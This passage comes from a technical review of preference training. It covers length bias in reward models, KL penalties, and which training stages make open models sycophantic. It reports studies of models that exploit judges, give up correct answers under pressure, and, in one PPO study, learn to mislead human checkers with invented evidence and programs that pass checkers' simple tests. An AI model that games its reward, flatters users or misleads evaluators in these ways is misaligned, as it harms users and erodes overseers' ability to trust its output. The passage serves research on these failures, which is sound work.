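Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) similarly found, in *Loose lips sink ships*, that scores rose strongly with length when a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model. To reduce this bias, they train a much smaller model with a higher learning rate alongside the reward model. The smaller model tends to pick up simple patterns such as length, so discarding it after training removes much of the length signal.

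These effects explain why length often increases early and uses little of the KL budget, but Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL across their settings. Models with the same average length could differ considerably in KL divergence and win rate.

### The length signal under tight budgets and penalties

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much the DPO models' implicit reward, the log-ratio that stands in for a judge's score, depended on length. For each model and checkpoint, they fitted a straight line predicting this log-ratio from the length of the model's own answers. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and it explained more under smaller KL budgets at every model size. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, whether from its size or its KL budget, relies more on simple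 features.

If that is right, a tighter limit makes the remaining change in the model depend more on length, the opposite of what a developer would want. The RLCD result from Singhal and colleagues supports this, since the share of the gain that did not depend on length fell when they raised β. Their WebGPT result is evidence against it.

But length can account for a larger share of the log-ratio's variance without answers getting longer. Suppose the variance is 0.4 under a tight budget and length explains half of it, while under a loose budget the variance is 10 and length explains a fifth. Length then accounts for 0.2 in the tight case and 2 in the loose one. So answers can get shorter as β rises, as Park and colleagues observed, even as length explains a larger share of a smaller variance.

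*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that Park and colleagues trained with an explicit length penalty, using three values of β and two penalty strengths on each of two datasets. The penalty shortened the answers, but the paper reports that in 11 of the 12 settings, length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in the implicit reward on the model's own answers. On the answers in the preference data, the implicit reward showed little or no dependence on length, so a developer who tested it only there would have thought the problem solved.

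The figure probably overstates how much these models still favoured length. Because each token adds a non-negative amount to the expected log-ratio, a model's own longer answers will tend to have higher log-ratios even if training never changed when it stops. *LaSeR* (2025) illustrates this outside preference training by comparing a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with its base model on 32 attempts at one competition mathematics problem. The log-ratio rose with the number of tokens in every attempt, and longer attempts tended to end with higher log-ratios, although incorrect solutions to reasoning tasks are generally longer than correct ones.

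The implicit reward is still a poor guide for further optimization, whatever makes it depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with beam search, a method that builds several candidate answers at once and keeps the most likely. The experiment used it on a finished DPO summarizer to find answers with a high implicit reward, and the answers became much longer once the search kept more than five candidates.

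### Whether the cost of tightening is acceptable

On the bounded-exploitation reading, a developer can limit answer length by raising β. The runs with a length-only score suggest that even a modest penalty prevents the worst padding. The remaining growth can be small, as with Phi-2, or with LLaMA on WebGPT at β = 0.12, where answers were 20 percent longer than the SFT model's.

Raising β lowered quality in each of these experiments where the researchers measured it. The win rate fell on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets and in the *ODIN* sweep. A KL limit that made the judge's preference for length a secondary concern would have let developers remove the extra length and keep the other gains. On RLCD, the higher β lowered the win rate without shortening answers.

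Supporters of a tight limit can object that automated evaluators also favour long answers, so some of the apparent loss may come only from the answers being shorter. Park and colleagues mention an earlier study of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rate and the number of distinct tokens in an answer had a correlation of 0.96. The objection is plausible for WebGPT, where the tighter limit halved the length. It does not explain RLCD, where the answers became slightly longer and still lost more often, or the comparison in which Park and colleagues matched lengths and found that the length-penalized models did better.

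Whether extra length is a fault depends partly on what users want. Lamparth and colleagues conclude from their review that part of the correlation between reward and length reflects real content. They also cite an experiment that trained a model against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should include. The model's answers grew longer, and independent judges rated the trained model above its starting point for completeness but below it for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. The experiment used a single run, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

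Newer reward models show the same pattern. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and score for reward models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, but a developer could not safely assume that a current reward model is neutral about length and rely on β to prevent any remaining growth in answer length.

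A tight KL limit may do less harm to a much larger assistant than it did to the models in the PPO and DPO experiments of Singhal, Park, Rafailov and their colleagues. Those were all open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models relied less on length and lost less quality as the budget grew. A larger reward model alone seems unlikely to help much, since Singhal and colleagues found that reward models with 13 billion parameters predicted preferences only marginally more accurately than those with 7 billion.

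## Whether sycophancy comes from preference training or from earlier stages

In the length experiments, researchers could compare every trained model with the SFT model it came from. People who use a released assistant see only the final model, so if it agrees too readily, they can't tell whether it learned to do so during preference training or earlier. The difference matters because a KL limit restrains sycophancy that preference training would add but preserves any that was already there.

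### What a KL penalty preserves

Suppose an SFT model sides with the user's stated opinion 85 percent of the time, about the rate researchers have measured in one open model. Suppose also that the judge scores every agreeing answer 0.2 points above every other answer, or 0.2 points below. The exact solution multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β) in the first case and divides them by it in the second.

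| Judge | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Favours agreement by 0.2 points | 87% | 98% |
| Neutral | 85% | 85% |
| Favours disagreement by 0.2 points | 82% | 43% |

At β = 1, the two biased judges produce assistants that differ by only five points, so testing either assistant would show that it is sycophantic but almost nothing about the judge. The difference is visible under the looser limit, where a good judge can also correct the sycophancy.

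Correcting sycophancy uses KL, just as exploiting the judge does. By the two-outcome formula, lowering the rate from 85 to 50 percent takes at least 0.34 nats on these prompts, and lowering it to 10 percent takes at least 1.40. A developer who allowed only 0.3 nats on these prompts could not get this model down to 50 percent, whatever the judge preferred.

High sycophancy in a released assistant is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless we know the rate before preference training. Companies rarely publish that rate, but some open models come with checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each stage of training. Four studies from 2026 use such checkpoints to investigate which stage introduces sycophancy.

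### The dispute over base models

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet gone through SFT, are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* recounts the dispute. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion parameters or more. It increased with model size, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased it further. That same year, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests, on opinions about language research, on OpenAI's base models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the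 later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* attributes much of the conflict to measurement. It tests 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. It measures deference by putting a line such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and capitulation by having the user object after the model has answered.

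They also distinguished how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The lead is the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model changes to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a push of 2 overturns a lead of 1, but a larger push of 3 does not overturn a lead of 6. Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions. The number of changed answers can therefore fall even as users' claims gain influence.

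Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. The researchers tested which claim influenced the model more in ten comparisons, such as a professor's statement against one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Base and released models ordered the claims the same way in 196 of 200 cases. SFT and preference training changed the size of these effects but rarely their direction, so any model later used as the reference for a KL penalty would already tend to defer.

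Capitulation followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had little confidence in, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they were most confident in. Much of this capitulation was present by the end of SFT. In Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most and DPO reduced the rate. In the institute's OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. Each measurement depends on the single token in which a model names its choice, so the results may not hold for longer answers in which the model reasons first.

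### Scores before and after the preference stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of behaviour in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They followed Tülu 3, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, through every stage with available checkpoints. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO, and SmolLM3 with a related method that also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

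The scores come from three existing tests. In SycEval, the model answers questions about mathematics and medicine, then faces arguments for a wrong answer, some of which include a claim of expertise or an invented citation. The score is the share of these arguments that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their beliefs and then asks the model to choose between two positions. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, and a language model judges whether the reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

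| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference stage | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
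| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model scored at least 92 percent as high as the same model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Across all nine, the average increase was about a quarter of a point. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role and that developers should start correcting sycophancy when they select data for pretraining and SFT.

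The 92 percent figure understates the importance of the preference stage on the opinion test. A model that sides with the user half the time is neutral on that test, so the comparison should start at 50 percent. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 points above after DPO, so 83 percent of the final excess was already present after SFT.

The ELEPHANT averages also leave out the largest changes, which appeared on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. This part of the test uses only posts where readers judged that the poster had. After DPO, Olmo 3 avoided direct guidance on 84 percent of these posts, up from 66, but accepted the poster's framing on 71 percent, down from 88. A preference stage can make a model avoid direct guidance more often while accepting the user's framing less often, and an average over sycophantic behaviours may hide both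 changes.

Olmo 3's largest rise on the opinion test after SFT, 11.7 points, came in the last round of reinforcement learning rather than in preference training. That round rewarded correctness and had no KL penalty. Yang and colleagues do not establish why the score rose. The reward does not measure agreement with opinions, so the rise could be a side effect of letting the model change without that penalty, but that is a guess.

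They also looked for sycophancy in the training data by comparing a model's internal activations on agreeing and disagreeing answers to find a direction that separates the two, then measuring how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from SFT. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because DPO learns from the difference between the answers in a pair, and the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The highest-scoring datasets for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are also math problems about named people, so the measurement may partly pick up a style of writing. Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activations barely increased its sycophancy.

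The stages are also hard to separate because much of the SFT data was written by larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. If one company's model learned to flatter by exploiting a judge, another developer's SFT model can learn to flatter by imitating its answers. The flattery would then appear before the second developer's preference training but still result from exploiting a judge, in a run whose KL limit nobody outside the first company knows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this influence.

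### A preference stage that more than doubled capitulation

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints and found that sycophancy increased mainly during preference training. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", without naming another answer. Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12.5 percent of the time after SFT, 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent after the last round of reinforcement learning.

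The DPO data help to explain the increase. In 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote the preferred answer and a version with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the answers in these pairs, on the assumption that the larger model's are usually better. The larger model was also much more sycophantic, capitulating 13.6 percent of the time against 0.6 percent for the smaller one. For nearly all the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those of 23 open models.

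Blank and colleagues trained new models from the same SFT checkpoints on different preference data.

| SFT model | Preference data | Capitulation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | None | 12.5% |
| | Official mixture | 31.6% |
| | Pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 only | 21.1% |
| | Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
| | Qwen3-0.6B preferred over Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Tülu 3 | None | 11.4% |
| | Official mixture | 7.0% |
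| | Olmo 3's official mixture | 28.6% |
| | Tülu 3's prompts, Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0% |

Preference training on the same starting model tripled capitulation when the labels favored the large model's answers and nearly eliminated it when the labels were reversed to favor the small model's. Similarly, in the Tülu 3 runs, the developers' own data lowered the rate, while data built from the two Qwen3 models more than doubled it.

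The reversed run is not a way to make an assistant honest, because imitating the weaker model did other damage. Accuracy on the full question set fell from 56.3 to 39.3 percent, partly because the model was wordy and often hit the length limit before it named an answer. When the user named a wrong answer, the model still went along with it 82 percent of the time.

### Why the two writers' difference reaches the student

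The mathematics of DPO suggests why the student picks up a difference between the models that wrote its data. Let p₊(y) be the probability that the model behind the preferred answers writes y, and p₋(y) the probability that the model behind the rejected answers does. For a pair of answers, the log-odds that y₁ is the preferred one are

log[ p₊(y₁)/p₋(y₁) ] − log[ p₊(y₂)/p₋(y₂) ].

This has the Bradley-Terry form, with log(p₊/p₋) as the score. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective then becomes

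π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( p₊(y)/p₋(y) )^(1/β).

An answer becomes more common if the larger model was more likely to write it than the smaller one, whether or not the answer is good. Blank and colleagues used the log-ratio of the two models' capitulation rates as a proxy for this difference in likelihood. Across 15 student models trained on answers from different pairs of models, the log-ratio explained 76 percent of the variation in the students' capitulation.

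Sycophancy spread this way fits the definition of exploitation, because the student earns reward for a habit that makes its answers worse. But it can happen without the student searching for strange answers that a judge scores wrongly. The score above predicts the labels as well as any score can, so the problem is the assumption that everything that distinguishes a large model from a small one is an improvement.

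Inspecting the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 contained a factual correction by the user, and none of those rewarded the model for giving in. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored how far each answer endorsed the user's stance, the quantity that Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem depends on. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. By that measure the data discouraged sycophancy, yet the trained model capitulated more. The theorem is exact for the prompts it is applied to, but the training data contained almost no prompts in which a user objects to a correct answer, so a model's behavior on those prompts depends on how it generalizes from the rest.

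Blank and colleagues also tried removing the pairs most responsible for capitulation. Their method had worked on another unwanted behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 pairs did little to reduce capitulation. They also trained on smaller random samples of the data built from the two Qwen3 models. Capitulation was 14.3 percent with 10,000 pairs, 27.3 percent with 50,000 and 33.0 percent with 100,000. Each run made one pass through its data, so runs with fewer pairs were also shorter, and this comparison is the closest the study comes to testing early stopping. Capitulation grew at roughly the pace at which the model learned to favour the preferred answers, so stopping early to avoid it would have sacrificed a similar share of what the model learned from the data.

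### Why the studies disagree about Olmo 3

Both studies found that Olmo 3's scores rose after DPO, but by different amounts. Yang and colleagues found increases on all three of their tests, and these were three of the four increases they found overall. The largest was 4.0 points, while Blank and colleagues measured a rise of 19 points.

Most of the gap probably arises because SycEval's user always proposes a particular wrong answer. Blank and colleagues ran a side test with six challenges of that kind, and Olmo 3 gave in 97.5 percent of the time after SFT and 96.7 percent after DPO. The rate after SFT was already so high that DPO had little room to raise it. With challenges that named no answer, the model gave in 12.5 percent of the time after SFT. That was 40 percent of its rate after DPO, compared with the 95 percent that Yang and colleagues found on SycEval.

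The studies also differ in other ways. In half of the SycEval trials the wrong claim comes before the question, so the score mixes deference with capitulation. The score also averages over mathematics, where Olmo 3 gave up more correct answers after DPO (53.5 percent, up from 46.9), and medicine, where it gave up fewer (82.2 percent, down from 86.7). Blank and colleagues instead used questions that every model could answer, many of them easy, and required a one-letter reply.

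The studies agree that DPO did not make the official Tülu 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer. The rate fell on SycEval and in the test by Blank and colleagues, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also reports a fall. However, training on the same preference data increased the model's agreement with opinions by 7.2 points, mostly on philosophical questions.

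To learn whether preference training made an assistant sycophantic, a developer therefore needs to examine each kind of sycophancy separately. In these open models, deference and agreement with a named wrong answer mostly came from earlier stages. Giving in to a bare objection came partly from SFT, and preference data could then increase or nearly remove it.

### Which questions a model yields on

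These figures are averages over many questions, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Huang and Cai (2026) examined this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models, 504 of them saved during pretraining. They gave each model a short moral account, such as one by someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, calling the act wrong or acceptable, so that every checkpoint defended the same position. The user then stated an opinion, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark. Capitulation is the increase in the probability that the model changes its verdict, compared with after a neutral remark.

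In most model lines, capitulation was present before SFT or preference training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rise caused by an opposing opinion went from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction-like text late in pretraining. Apertus, another open model, stayed low until SFT, which lifted it from 0.10 to 0.27. The typical change between the base and released models was 0.11, with increases in some lines and decreases in others. The opposing verdicts were fixed regardless of which answer was right, so some of the shifts toward them were corrections.

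Huang and Cai then examined which questions a model yields on. For each checkpoint, they measured how much pressure moved the model on every question and tested how well these measurements predicted the released model's pattern. A score of 0 means that the measurements add nothing to a prediction based on the model's behavior without pressure, and 1 means that they predict the pattern perfectly. In the line that leads to Olmo 3 Instruct, the pretraining checkpoints scored 0.15 or less, the SFT checkpoint 0.53, and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. Tülu 3's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85 percent of the remaining error in predicting its pattern, while a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19 percent.

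A DPO checkpoint should predict the released model well in any case, because only one stage of training separates them. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the SFT checkpoint already scored 0.89, so DPO had little to add. The jump from 0.53 to 0.92 for Olmo 3 Instruct is stronger evidence that preference training changed where that model yields, even though its average moved only slightly.

Changes in how often a model agrees with the user on individual prompts use KL even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose a model agrees half the time on every prompt, and training raises the rate to 70 percent on half of the prompts and lowers it to 30 percent on the others. The average remains 50 percent, but the KL on each prompt is at least 0.08 nats. An average score that doesn't change during the preference stage is therefore weak evidence that a KL limit kept the model close to its starting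 point.

### What the checkpoints reveal about the KL limit

None of the four studies tested a KL limit directly. Three evaluated models that other people had trained, so they had no β to vary. Blank and colleagues trained models themselves, using the Olmo 3 recipe's β of 5 in all their main DPO runs, but did not report how much KL any run used. With β, the starting model and the prompts fixed, capitulation still ranged from 0.6 to 38.1 percent depending on which answers counted as preferred. The value of β alone is therefore a poor predictor of how sycophantic a model will become.

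A β of 5 may also be a weaker constraint than it appears, because the runs used a normalized form of DPO. In the Tülu 3 recipe, normalized DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens. If these runs did the same, a β of 5 acts on a 250-token answer like a β of 0.02 in ordinary DPO.

Doubling β tightens the KL limit and, in the exact solution, halves the change in log-odds, provided that training treats all capitulating answers alike. Olmo 3's SFT model started at 12.5 percent. By this rough calculation, the data that produced 38 percent would have given about 23 percent, and the reversed data that produced 0.6 percent would have given about 3 percent. The tighter limit would keep both results closer to the starting rate but do nothing to lower that rate. These rates are the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer changed, so they only approximate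 the probabilities in the formula.

Blank and colleagues tried six alternatives to DPO that also learn from preferred and rejected answers, and all produced at least as much capitulation as DPO. Two of them, ORPO and SimPO, have no reference model, and their capitulation rates were 44.1 and 39.2 percent, against 31.6 percent for DPO, as would be expected if a tie to the reference model limits capitulation. But IPO, which has such a tie, reached 42.4 percent, and the researchers changed other settings between methods. Plain SFT on the preferred answers gave 21.3 percent, so imitation without any contrast accounted for less than half of DPO's increase.

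The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and training methods. Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, although Huang and Cai include some with up to 70 billion. Preference training mostly used DPO or a related method on fixed pairs of answers. When developers train against a separate reward model, the assistant generates new answers throughout training, so it has more chances to produce ones that the reward model overrates. Exploitation could contribute more to sycophancy in that setting than it did in these models.

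None of the studies had intermediate checkpoints of a commercial assistant. The closest evidence is Sharma and colleagues' record of Claude 2 during reinforcement learning, but the KL settings for that run are unknown.

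## Whether users' liking for agreement and detail counts as exploitation

Preference training can make an assistant more agreeable even when the judge correctly predicts annotators' choices, because annotators may prefer agreeable answers. If gold reward is what raters prefer, flattery and extra detail may raise it. That would not be overoptimization, because the assistant would not be exploiting an error in the judge.

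### An exploited judge and a wrong target

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the reward that training uses, the ratings that people give in ordinary conditions, and the quality that developers truly want. The gap between the training reward and true quality then splits into two parts:

training reward − true quality = (training reward − human rating) + (human rating − true quality)

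The first bracket is the judge's error in imitating its raters. An assistant that gains reward from this error is exploiting the judge, and fresh human ratings would reveal the exploitation. If the assistant instead gains reward from the second bracket, which is the raters' own error, it is pursuing the wrong target, and fresh ratings would make it look better.

In the job-application example, the judge gave 2 points to the long, flattering answer, which was worth 0.5. If raters would give it 1.5, then 0.5 points of the overrating come from the judge and 1 point from the raters. Under that assumption, as β falls from 1 to 0.25, the average human rating rises from 1.03 to 1.45 while true quality falls from 0.75 to 0.55. A developer who tuned β by asking raters would choose the loosest limit available.

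Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction. If a reward comes from a unit test or a proof checker, they treat a bias towards wrong answers as a fault in the checker. If it comes from people's choices, they regard the bias as a "statistical footprint" of those choices, and they conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preference data rather than a failure of reward modeling. Raters may favor an answer because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that judges become more sycophantic when they rate answers to their own prompts. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture, but the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to the GPT-4o update did come from users rating answers to their own prompts.

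A KL limit slows the assistant's movement towards anything the judge rewards, so it also limits the harm from a wrong target. But a developer has to set the limit by watching some measure of quality. When the assistant exploits the judge, human ratings eventually fall, so the developer can see where to stop, but they may never fall when the target itself is wrong. KL budgets aren't designed to correct that, because KL divergence doesn't measure what people should have preferred.

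Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a plain case of exploitation in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO against an ordinary reward model. After one pass through the data, its answers were more than twice as long as the SFT model's and won fewer than 1 percent of comparisons judged by another language model. Automated evaluators tend to favor long answers, so these must have been very bad. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as supporters of a KL limit would predict. The flattery in released assistants looks different, since users in OpenAI's A/B tests seemed to like the updated GPT-4o.

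### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

The best evidence on whether people like sycophantic answers comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The human rate is zero because of how the posts were selected, but a model with good judgment should still have come much closer to it.

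Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a single reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. The affirming replies were GPT-4o's own. It also wrote the critical ones in the same style, but using the arguments from the forum's human reply. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

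In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight turns. According to the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

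The table gives the difference the affirming version made. The scales run from 1 to 7, except for trust, which runs from 0 to 7.

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
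| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thought more highly of the reply that took their side, and it left them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues found that 75 percent of participants who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an affirming one. A warm, human-like tone changed neither their sense of being right nor their willingness to make amends, so the effect came from the content of the reply. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less but were swayed just as much.

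The imagined conflicts are better evidence than the live chats on whether the target is wrong. The forum's readers had agreed that the person in each imagined conflict was at fault, so an affirming reply was probably bad advice, and people still rated it higher. In the live chats nobody knew who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes. A chatbot that condemns every user also gives poor advice, so some participants may have preferred the affirming version because it was right about them.

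The study also had no neutral replies for comparison, so the gap in willingness to make amends may partly come from the critical replies prompting apologies. Cheng and colleagues left neutral replies out because they found that people often read them as approval. Each participant also saw only one version, whereas annotators usually compare two answers side by side and may notice that one merely agrees. All participants rated the replies from the point of view of the person in the conflict, so the results are better evidence about ratings from users than about those from hired annotators.

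Participants' rating of the affirming chatbot rested on a mistake about the product. They wanted an outside opinion and believed they had received one, describing the affirming chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective. A defender of user preferences could object that people are entitled to like what they like, and that calling the target wrong replaces their judgment with a researcher's. This would be persuasive if users knew what they were getting, but their mistake is a reason to distrust the rating whatever the researchers' taste.

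### Approval without correctness

In personal advice, people can disagree about which answer is best. Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with right answers so that they could compare people's approval with correctness. In one, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. They recruited 35 people to check the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each program.

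For the reading task, they tried two judges, one trained on human evaluations of that task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, a program earned reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and judge | Change in human approval | Checkers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that checkers accepted, before and after |
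|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judge | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena judge | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and passed the students' tests, which the models had never seen.

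The results for the programming judge come closest to separating the two kinds of error. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' ratings, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two students' ratings. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the ratings. So most of the problem came from the limits of what the students could see in ten minutes, and a judge that imitated them perfectly would probably have led the model to write similar programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the model's answers became more correct, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

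A later critique on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes the reading results. Its examination of the code found that training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, so the model could rarely have found the right answer. The judge saw no passage at all and could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. The critique also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short.

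The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena judge, using a newer model and giving both the model and the judge the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. With the newer model and the cut passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so much of the gain came from access to the whole passage. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators also have limited information. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the models in the other two settings, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

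The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It supports a narrower claim, that training improves whatever the judge can check. Judges rewarded correct answers when they had the passage and persuasive ones when they didn't. Many real ratings are like those made without the passage. A user who asks about a medical symptom often cannot check the reply, and someone who asks for feedback on their own poem has no passage to consult.

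### Whether people want longer answers

Human preference data favor longer answers, but less strongly than the length of assistants' answers might suggest. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that people chose the longer answer in 58 percent of 5,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data. The figure does not control for content, and raters may have chosen longer answers because they often contain more useful information.

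Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on this data and fitted a curve of score against length. Scores rose steeply with length among short answers, flattened among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. If raters simply liked more words, one might expect scores to keep rising. The flattening fits the idea that very short answers leave things out and that adding more soon stops helping, but a reward model that had learned a crude rule from limited data could produce the same curve.

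Their correction trains the reward model until its scores no longer follow the fitted curve. The corrected model became less accurate on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and more accurate on the other pairs, with a slight loss overall. Zhao and colleagues take the lower accuracy on the first group as evidence that the model no longer relies on a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would be right on every pair in that group. But the correction also removes any part of the link between length and reward that came from better content, and the small overall loss may reflect that. If part of the correlation is real, as Lamparth and colleagues concluded, its right value is probably not zero and probably differs between questions. Zhao and colleagues cite another method that adjusts the reward according to the prompt.

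A direct test would show people the same content at two lengths. Researchers who evaluate language models have used a statistical adjustment instead. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judges each assistant's answers against those of a baseline, and an assistant could raise its score just by writing more. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the revised version fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the assistant and the difference in length. The benchmark then reports the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length. If an assistant wins 60 percent of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of that to longer answers, its adjusted win rate is about 53 percent.

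*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that proprietary models generally moved up the rankings after the adjustment because their answers were often shorter, and that this pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the evaluator's preference for longer answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Chatbot Arena voters may also prefer longer answers.

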